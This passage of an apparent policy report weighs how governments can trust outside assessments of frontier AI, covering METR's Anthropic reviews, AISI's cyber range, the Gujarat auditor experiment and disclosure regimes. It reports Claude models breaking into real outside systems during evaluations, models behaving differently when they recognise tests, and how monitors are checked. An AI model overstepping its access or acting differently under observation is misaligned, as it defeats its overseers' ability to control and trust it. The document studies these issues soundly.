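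Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publication.

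A government told only that outside reviewers "agreed that the risk was low" would have an accurate summary but understand the situation poorly, because the reviewers' agreement depended on the models' limits, which Anthropic was working to overcome.

METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. It had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speedup came from AI helping with the research. If AI speeds up AI research,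 dangerous capabilities may arrive sooner than other governments expect.

METR concluded that the models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the main evidence was a combined benchmark score that had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval does not capture all the uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

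METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but its estimate that AI was responsible for most of it, perhaps 80%, was a guess. Even with all this access, some of the evidence was weak. Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, but The Indian Express notes that this figure came from informal polls and interviews. People are not very good at estimating how long their work would have taken under other conditions. A twelvefold gain in each person's output would also be hard to reconcile with models improving only twice as fast, unless something else was slowing the research.

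METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and list in general terms which important evidence it could and could not discuss. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes METR as saying that the public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement more than METR considered ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

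A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows what the public report left out. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. It agreed that the July models posed low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

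Outside access therefore exposed a gap between the public and private accounts. Foreign governments learned of the gap without seeing most of the evidence, so they have to decide how far to trust METR, much as one would expect from O'Neill's argument about auditors.

### Britain's hardest cyber range

The AI Security Institute (AISI) produced more direct evidence in December 2026 using a cyber range, a simulated computer network that testers can attack without harming anyone. AISI spent five months building the range, called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range imitates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. A security company, SpecterOps, helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review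 its defences. AISI did not deliberately plant a way in. It told each model to take control of the protected research systems and left the model to find its own method.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, after an infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Twelve successes in twelve independent attempts imply a true success rate above about 78%, at the 95% confidence level, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

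The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off their safeguards against cyber misuse. The range had automated protection, but no security team, human or AI, was watching for intruders. The range was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations depend on. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. AISI described this as a position of "assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). It plans to test the next version from two starting points, one inside the network and one outside.

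In other respects the test may understate what the models can do, because better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve their results. Peter Haigh of the NCSC thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided, but he did not take the result as proof that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation.

Success in a test shows much more than failure, because a model can hide an ability but cannot easily fake one. Zero Energy is therefore good evidence that the two models are dangerous in the wrong hands, even after allowing for the setup error. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a September report by the security company Irregular, found that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges in a test on real software and hardware, and none of the "Elite" ones. A government reading this might have concluded that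 well-defended targets were beyond the model, and then seen it succeed in every completed run of AISI's hardest range three months later. Both results can be correct, since the targets and conditions were different.

### What a good test result leaves open

Even a well-designed test only samples behaviour under conditions that the tester chose. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by Britain's technology ministry (DSIT) and the NCSC, warns that a high benchmark score may not translate into finding and fixing real vulnerabilities. Officials therefore held weekly sessions using frontier models to scan the government's own public code. B's hospitals could similarly run the model alongside their doctors for some months before relying on it.

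Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, and Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. Tests can also make models behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cyber evaluations. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may be more reckless than it would be with real patients or a real power grid, and an assessor who sees only the test cannot easily tell how much difference this makes.

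Proving that something is absent is even harder. If a model makes no serious errors in *n* independent tests that resemble real use, a tester can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To support a claim of fewer than one missed allergy in 10,000 summaries, B's testers would need about 30,000 summaries with no misses. This calculation also assumes a random sample of cases, whereas an attacker would search for the rare input that makes the model fail.

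Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, or records of test sessions, and found three of the four incidents. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that its automated search had missed, which Anthropic discovered only while gathering material to share with METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and Anthropic found no further cases of similar or worse severity. The evidence for its claim is now much stronger than it was in July, but the claim still depends on one Claude model correctly identifying what another has done, because no team of human assessors could read 9.2 million transcripts.

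Test results also go out of date quickly. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier range, a 32-step attack that AISI thought would take a human about 20 hours. The results from Zero Energy came eight months later. AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length grows by about 45% during an eleven-week assessment like METR's.

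A developer may also have newer models by the time a review is published. METR's October review covered Anthropic's models as of July. By the time METR published it, Anthropic had finished training at least one newer internal model, going by the dates in The Indian Express. The NCSC now advises organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

### Assessing practices and safeguards

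An assessor who studies the developer as well as the model can avoid some of these problems. Suppose A's developer claims that it sends every new version to outside testers before release, that only 40 named employees can copy the weights, and that it can shut off a misbehaving agent within ten minutes. An auditor can compare release dates with test dates, examine the access logs and hold an unannounced shutdown drill. These checks do not require the model to behave naturally under test, and updating the model does not immediately make the findings out of date.

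Tests of safeguards can also make an absence of reported incidents more informative. If assessors secretly plant 200 examples of bad behaviour in the developer's logs and its monitoring catches 190, a month with no reported incidents is reasonable evidence that little went wrong, but it is very weak evidence if the monitoring catches only 60. The planted examples may be easier to spot than a capable model's real bad behaviour, so the measured catch rate is probably an upper limit on the real one.

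Examining a developer's practices can leave an assessor with doubts, as METR had about Anthropic's monitoring. Unchanged safeguards can also become inadequate as agents become more capable, because monitoring that contains a weak agent may fail against one that can break into a hardened network. An auditor who relies on logs needs some assurance that the developer has not altered them, which AVERI's higher levels address.

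Assessors are therefore much more likely to find the truth about some claims than about others. Suppose 95% of compliant developers and 10% of non-compliant ones would pass an audit of whether they send every version to outside testers. Starting from even odds, a pass raises the probability of compliance to about 0.90. If assessors are instead looking for a dangerous ability that a model may conceal, 95% of models without the ability and 70% of models with it might pass. From the same even odds, a pass then raises the probability that the ability is absent to only about 0.58. These numbers are again invented, but they suggest that B should ask A for promises about conduct that auditors can check against records. Such promises cover less than B would like, since a developer can send every model to outside testers and still release a dangerous one.

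## Independence from the developer and from governments

An assessor who finds a problem may have reasons to keep quiet about it. A consultancy may want the developer's business again next year, and a nonprofit may want early access to the next model. The case for outside assessment assumes that assessors report bad results anyway. How safe that assumption is depends largely on what the assessed party can do to them, and five questions bring most of this out:

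1. Who chooses the assessor?
2. Who pays?
3. Who grants access to the model, the staff and the records?
4. Who may publish the findings?
5. Who can end the relationship?

An assessor is independent of a developer to the extent that someone other than the developer chooses the assessor, pays it and controls what it can examine. Independence can be partial. If hospitals in state B use a model developed in state A, B's health ministry could choose and pay the people who test it, but they would still depend on the developer for access to anything beyond the released product.

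### The Gujarat experiment

Some of the best evidence on auditors' honesty comes from factories in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied a system that the Gujarat High Court introduced in 1996. Highly polluting plants must submit a yearly audit, for which an auditor visits the plant three times, measures pollutants in its smoke and waste water, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor.

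The formal safeguards were strong. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could strike off any who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

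Duflo and colleagues randomly picked about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and worked with the regulator to change the rules for them. For two years, the researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The rules stayed the same for the other plants, but near the end the colleges checked a sample of them too, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

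Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the back-checks put 59% of plants over it. Auditors reported 73% of their readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the back-checks fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings, and the new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new ones, so the improvement did not come simply from better firms replacing worse ones.

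Pollution also fell at the plants under the new rules, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punishes violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants seem to have cleaned up where an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty.

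Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they could not tell which one produced the results. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on each other, because a central fund would do little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor, and without back-checks an auditor could take a higher fee and keep inventing numbers. They warn that the effects might fade after two years if, for example, the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

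### How much dishonesty a clean report can survive

In the worked example of restraint and racing, a government needed odds better than 2 to 1, or a probability above 2/3, that the other country was trustworthy before it would show restraint. In the same example, 90% of compliant countries would get a clean assessment. Let *q* be the share of non-compliant countries that would also get one. If the government starts at even odds, a clean assessment raises them to 0.9/*q*, so it justifies restraint only if *q* is below 45%.

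In the example, *q* was 30% because honest assessors missed 30% of non-compliant countries. If assessors also suppress a fraction *s* of the failures they do find, then *q* = 0.3 + 0.7*s*, which reaches 0.45 when *s* is about 0.21. Clean reports therefore become useless for this purpose if assessors hide slightly more than one in five of the failures they find. A more suspicious government that starts from a belief of 1/3 needs *q* to be below 22.5%, so assessors who miss 30% could not persuade it even if they hid nothing.

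The Gujarat results fall on both sides of the threshold. Under the old rules, about 44% of readings were really over the limit and false reports made up 29% of all readings, so about 65% of violations passed as clean. Under the new rules, the figures were 38.5% and 5.4%, so about 14% passed. In the worked example, a clean report raises the belief from 1/2 to only 0.58 if *q* is 65%, but to 0.87 if *q* is 14%. At 14%, even the suspicious government reaches 0.76 and chooses restraint. These are net rates for pollution readings, and there is no reason to expect the same rates for AI developers. But the experiment shows that the rules for appointing, paying and checking auditors can determine whether a clean report is worth acting on.

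### What carries over to AI

AI assessors face pressures other than fees. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR takes no payment from AI companies but has acknowledged that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to keep relations "cordial". Some people on one of its projects also had close personal relationships with company staff. The consulting firm Accenture agreed in September 2026 to place evaluators inside Anthropic, while another part of the firm has a deal to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. There is no evidence that either assessor has softened a finding, and METR has published sharp criticism of Anthropic. But Accenture's arrangement resembles Enron's with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which also earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored signs of fraud.

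Developers can also weaken an assessment by giving the assessor too little time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio received four, NPR reports, and narrowed its tests to fit. A standard that several evaluators have adopted says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". For a foreign government, a rushed assessment is as damaging as a dishonest one. In the worked example, if rushed but honest assessors miss 45% of non-compliant developers instead of 30%, their clean reports no longer justify restraint.

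Random assignment would be hard to copy in AI evaluation. Gujarat had between 34 and 42 audit firms doing much the same work. There are only a few dozen AI evaluation organisations in the world, according to Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an American nonprofit, and a team that specialises in biology cannot take over a cyber test. A public body could still draw lots in any specialty with more than one qualified team. It should probably appoint teams for long terms, because Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need time to learn a client's books, and a frontier developer is at least as hard to learn.

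Back-checks look more promising. A second team could repeat a random sample of the first team's tests on the same saved version of the model, without the first team knowing which tests. The developer would have to keep that version and let the second team in, and this is where AI compares worst with Gujarat. A Gujarat plant that submitted no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, though about 30% of the plants in the study still submitted none in a given year. An AI developer can usually decline. Gujarat's auditors also had a legal limit to measure against. AI developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and outsiders often cannot check whether they stay within their own limits, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a November letter from AISI to the British prime minister.

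Reputation may keep AI assessors honest to some extent. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in a market with few firms have more to lose from a false report, but add that recent American history shows reputation is not enough without regulatory oversight. METR would lose most of its influence if outsiders caught it hiding a bad result. However, its candour about Anthropic is weak evidence about developers that never invite it in. Developers with the most to hide have the most reason not to invite it, so the published reviews probably make the industry look better than it is.

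### The White House accord

The most prominent plan for outside auditing leaves most of this power with the companies. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

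The accord originally had no deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December, officials and the six companies agreed that each company would form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026. Each company is also to announce a plan for its technical controls by that date and have minimum internal standards for them by 31 January 2027. The companies will "aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January. However, Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no binding deadline for finishing their work.

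| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor? | The plant | Researchers, by lot | The company |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | The company |
| Who grants access? | The plant, under a legal duty | The plant, under a legal duty | The company |
| Who receives the report? | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | A committee of the company's board |
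| Who can end the relationship? | The plant | Not the plant | The company |

The accord is weaker on these questions than the system that failed in Gujarat, where a regulator at least received the reports. It provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. The law firm Crowell & Moring likewise treats it as voluntary and light-touch in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

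The board committee still makes it harder for an engineering team to hide a problem from the directors, who could be liable if they ignored one. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to write standards, which could give auditors a minimum period of access or a right to publish. Until the standards do so, the government of country B may learn that a developer has hired an auditor but not what the auditor examined or found. B would then have no way to estimate *q*, and so no good reason to change its mind about the developer.

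### Proposals for more independent assessors

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at the time. The fund would set the conditions assessors must meet and rotate those who had worked with one company for too long.

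A voluntary fund pooled by the companies would closely resemble the central payment in Gujarat, but it would settle only who chooses the assessors and who pays them. Companies would still control the assessors' access. Pooling money may also raise antitrust problems for competitors, which Koivula and Tlaie would address by having an independent nonprofit run the fund. A harder problem is that companies could stop contributing. Even if none did, they might all prefer assessors who were strict about individual products and lenient about the industry as a whole. A compulsory levy would remove the threat of withdrawal, but it would require a law.

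Fathom wants governments to set safety outcomes and license private "independent verification organizations" to check that AI products meet them. Developers whose products passed might get some protection from lawsuits, or cheaper insurance. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, an account of a workshop it held in Paris in February 2026, predicts that competition among verifiers would keep improving the tests, but concedes that demand is still too weak to support the market at scale.

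Gujarat's auditors also held government certificates and competed for business, and competition drove the price of an audit below the cost of taking the measurements. If a developer can choose its verifier and a pass protects it in court, it has more reason than a Gujarat plant did to look for a lenient one. The proposal could still work if the licensing authority assigned the verifiers itself, or if it repeated enough of their tests to catch the lenient ones and revoked their licences. Repeating the tests would require the government to have its own testers, and Fathom thinks governments lack that expertise. Country B would also have to decide whether to accept licences issued by A's government.

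A legal safe harbour is a rule that bars companies from suing researchers, or closing their accounts, for testing products in good faith. It would help researchers whom no company has chosen or paid, and who can therefore publish what they like. Koivula and Tlaie would add a protected channel through which assessors could report interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate. Companies can reasonably object that criminals would also claim to be researchers. Requiring researchers to register would reduce that risk, but then somebody has to decide who may register. A safe harbour also covers only products that researchers can already access. It would not get SecureBio another week with an unreleased model, or stop a company from punishing a critic by not inviting them back.

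To counter the companies' bargaining power, Kokotajlo proposes a law that requires outside evaluations and specifies how extensive they must be. This is the most direct way to secure access for assessors, and without it the other proposals depend on the companies' goodwill. The drawback for country B is that only country A can pass such a law for A's developers, and A's government can use the same power to tell them which assessors to exclude.

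### National institutes and rival governments

A public institute such as AISI does better on some of the five questions than a private auditor. The British government appoints its staff and pays for its work, so a developer cannot threaten its income. AISI is therefore a third party to OpenAI or Anthropic, but not to a dispute between the United States and China, because Britain is an American ally and AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of Britain's signals intelligence agency. A Chinese official could respect AISI's technical work and still suspect that Britain would not publish a result that badly embarrassed the US government. That official would be even less willing to let AISI look for weaknesses in an unreleased Chinese model.

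People in public posts can also have ties to the companies. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, objected that Matt Clifford was taking a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a British agency that funds research. She called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter included in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). ARIA does not test models, but governments and companies recruit from the same small group of experts. Robin Bloomfield, a safety consultant who has worked for the British government on AI evaluations, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the developers.

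A biased assessor can still provide strong evidence when it reports something against its own side's interest. Suppose a national institute passes 99% of compliant developers from its own country and 65% of non-compliant ones. A rival state that initially thought a developer was 50% likely to be compliant would raise that estimate to only about 60% after a pass, but would cut it to about 3% after a failure. Beijing could therefore learn more from an American institute's criticism of an American model than from its praise. The same institute's criticism of a Chinese model would be much weaker evidence, since American companies compete with the model's developer.

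Governments also decide which results to publish. In January 2026 a British minister declined to tell Parliament whether AISI had tested the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. The minister replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on such tests (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Another state can therefore conclude nothing from AISI's silence about a model.

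### The American block on British testing

In November 2024 AISI published a report on a new Claude model that the British and American institutes had tested together before its release. Less than two years later, the American government was asking companies to withhold their models from the British testers, at least temporarily.

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on 1 September 2026. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that it was the first Anthropic model AISI had not been able to evaluate before release. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later told a parliamentary committee chair in a letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. The letter appears in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

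On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. The official said this was the policy for every new frontier model because "they're American companies". A British official then confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

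The security argument has some force. If a model can find unknown flaws in computer networks, whoever gets it first has a head start, and a government would want to repair its own systems before anyone else can search them for flaws. The argument is weaker for a model the company is about to sell to the public, though testers often work without the safeguards that customers face. The request also fitted an existing policy. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that an executive order of June 2026 had provided for a voluntary preview of the most capable models for the American government, ahead of any other "trusted partner".

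It is less clear how much the request stopped. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 to the request. This is plausible, but the launch came more than three weeks before Politico's story, and Bloomberg had reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, a few days before the Mythos 5.1 launch. If the policy covered every frontier model, the American review of Astra must have finished in time for the British one. The Indian Express notes that British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. "Block" may therefore be too strong a word for what was, at least formally, a request for Britain to wait for the American review.

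The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed the request, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name the other models or announce any written agreement with Washington. NDTV Profit reported that Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Nothing the two governments have made public would prevent the White House from making the same request again.

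The companies appear to have complied with the first one without a legal order. AISI's independence from developers was little help, because either of the two parties it depended on for access could withdraw it. This also makes AISI's position harder for outsiders to interpret. Shortly before the launch of Mythos 5.1, AISI had published findings on "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by the previous model, Mythos 5. There is no evidence that Anthropic withheld the new model in response, and the exclusion of every organisation outside the United States points to another reason. But as long as access is discretionary, a foreign government cannot rule out such pressure, or know whether an institute that has lost access once will be more cautious about what it publishes next time.

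An American nonprofit would not clearly be safer from interference by the American government. In June the government temporarily used export restrictions to keep foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, and it could presumably also restrict what an American assessor shares abroad. B also has little chance of examining the government's own reviews, since the White House would not say whether it would publish the framework for them, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

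The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants Britain to be an "honest broker" that helps draw up one set of global standards for frontier AI. AISI has the technical skill for that role, and many countries that import American models would probably accept its findings. China has much less reason to accept them after watching Washington interrupt AISI's work. A team from both rival countries would address this problem better, since each government would choose some of the assessors and neither could dismiss the findings as foreign. But each would have to let people who work for its rival examine its most capable models.

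## What transparency reports tell another country

Few governments have testers who can examine a frontier model before its release, and even those testers can lose access, as Britain's experience shows. Officials in state B will usually learn about state A's hospital model mainly from what its developer chooses to publish. In the worked example of restraint and racing, a self-written report hardly changed the reader's belief, because the example assumed that 80% of non-compliant countries would publish a similar one. If the true share is much lower, a report would change B's belief more than it did in the example.

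Disclosures differ most in who can read them. Anyone can read a public report, including competitors and people looking for weaknesses, so developers leave a lot out. In a confidential filing, a developer gives its regulator details that it would not publish. This may help the regulator catch a problem, but another state sees none of it and is reassured only as far as it trusts the regulator. Governments also report to one another on their own laboratories or military programmes. These reports come from the state whose conduct is in doubt, and usually no regulator oversees that state.

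### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The main international scheme for public reports on AI began at the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May 2023. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution study, describes how it developed. By December 2023 the G7 countries had adopted a voluntary code of conduct that encourages developers to take 11 actions, such as identifying risks and reporting publicly. In March 2024 they committed to monitor how companies applied the code, with help from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD piloted a questionnaire that summer and launched it in February 2025.

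The first version had 39 questions in seven sections. The first five covered how an organisation evaluates risks, manages them and keeps its systems secure, what it tells users, who is responsible when something goes wrong, and how it labels AI-generated content. The last two covered safety research and benefits to society. Organisations could answer at any length and describe either one model or the whole company.

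By late November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 of them in 2025 and 35 in October and November 2026. About two-thirds of the organisations that reported in 2025 did so again. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea reported in both years. The list includes no reports from Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. Under the rules that Bogen and colleagues describe, to take part an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China meets none of these conditions, so the framework has so far done nothing to build trust between the United States and China.

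The OECD (2026) launched a revised questionnaire on 28 May 2026. It is simpler and more structured, and it covers AI agents. It also separates companies that develop models from those that build applications or only use them, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to it. More than 50 organisations pledged to report under the new version, but fewer than half had done so by late November. Amazon, which reported in 2025, and the French developer Mistral were among those that had not. They have not broken their pledge, because the OECD accepts reports at any time.

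The OECD does not review or verify any of these reports. According to its disclaimer, taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework, and recognition as a participant does not certify that an organisation follows even the Hiroshima code. Organisations must also leave out anything confidential. B's health ministry should therefore treat a Hiroshima report as the developer's account of itself and not let a supplier present it as a safety credential.

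### Duties in Europe and California

Under the European Union's code of practice, companies give most of the detail to a regulator, the European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter send the office their safety framework, a report on each model that may pose systemic risks, and reports of serious incidents. They publish summaries of the framework and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce those risks. Under a separate transparency chapter, signatories keep technical documentation that the AI Office can request, and pass some of it to companies that build the model into their own products. If B is outside the European Union, it may know that a detailed report on its hospital model exists but have no right to read it.

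California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires developers to publish more. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. Every frontier developer must list a new model's languages, intended uses and general restrictions, the kind of information a hospital in B needs.

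Other information goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Developers must report critical safety incidents to it within 15 days, and large developers must send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that legislators removed these internal assessments from the public disclosures before the bill passed. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

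| | Content | Audience | Checking | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima framework | Risk management, security, governance and research | The public | None by the OECD | None |
| EU code of practice | Safety framework, model reports and serious incidents | The AI Office, with some public summaries | The AI Office can demand information and evaluate models | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
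| SB 53 | Safety framework, risk summaries and critical incidents | The public, but incidents and internal-use risks go to the state | No routine audit, but employees who report violations have legal protection | Up to $1 million per violation |

A developer with revenue of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million in Europe, 300 times the most that California could seek for a single violation. Only California's attorney general can seek that penalty. Private parties cannot sue over non-compliance, according to the National Law Review, so a hospital in B that relied on a false report would have no claim under the California law.

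The Californian law has other gaps from a foreign government's point of view. State officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law does not provide for sharing them with other countries. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly report on incidents, which B can read, but it will contain only anonymous, combined data. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government". A developer can therefore comply fully with SB 53 without discussing whether American agencies might use its model against B's power grid, even if that is B's main fear.

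California may soon require more. On 18 November 2026 the state recommended legislation that would set safety and security standards and require continuing oversight of developers (Varona 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

### The unravelling argument

Even voluntary reports could be informative, for a reason that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each described in separate 1981 papers. If a seller knows the quality of a product and can prove it at no cost, buyers who understand this will suspect a silent seller of hiding something. Every seller with better than the worst possible news therefore has a reason to disclose it.

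When one developer publishes its results, others can gain a reason to publish theirs, a process economists call unravelling. Suppose developers X, Y and Z have measured the share of attacks their safeguards block, and the results are 90%, 60% and 30% respectively. B knows the three results but not which developer got which. If nobody publishes, B expects 60% from each. X can improve on that by publishing its 90%. B then knows that the other two average 45%, so Y does better by publishing its 60%. B can then work out that Z's figure is 30%, whether or not Z publishes.

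A modest drawback to publishing is enough to keep some developers silent. Suppose publishing helps competitors or attackers, and a developer would accept a 20-point drop in B's estimate to avoid this. X still publishes, because 90 minus 20 is 70, which is better than the 60 it would get if everyone stayed silent. Y stays silent, because publishing would leave it with 60 minus 20, or 40, and silence gets it 45. B can then no longer tell a developer that blocks 60% of attacks from one that blocks 30%.

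Disclosure must be free, but developers must also tell the truth, and B must be able to compare what they publish and know when they are holding something back.

### Truthful statements

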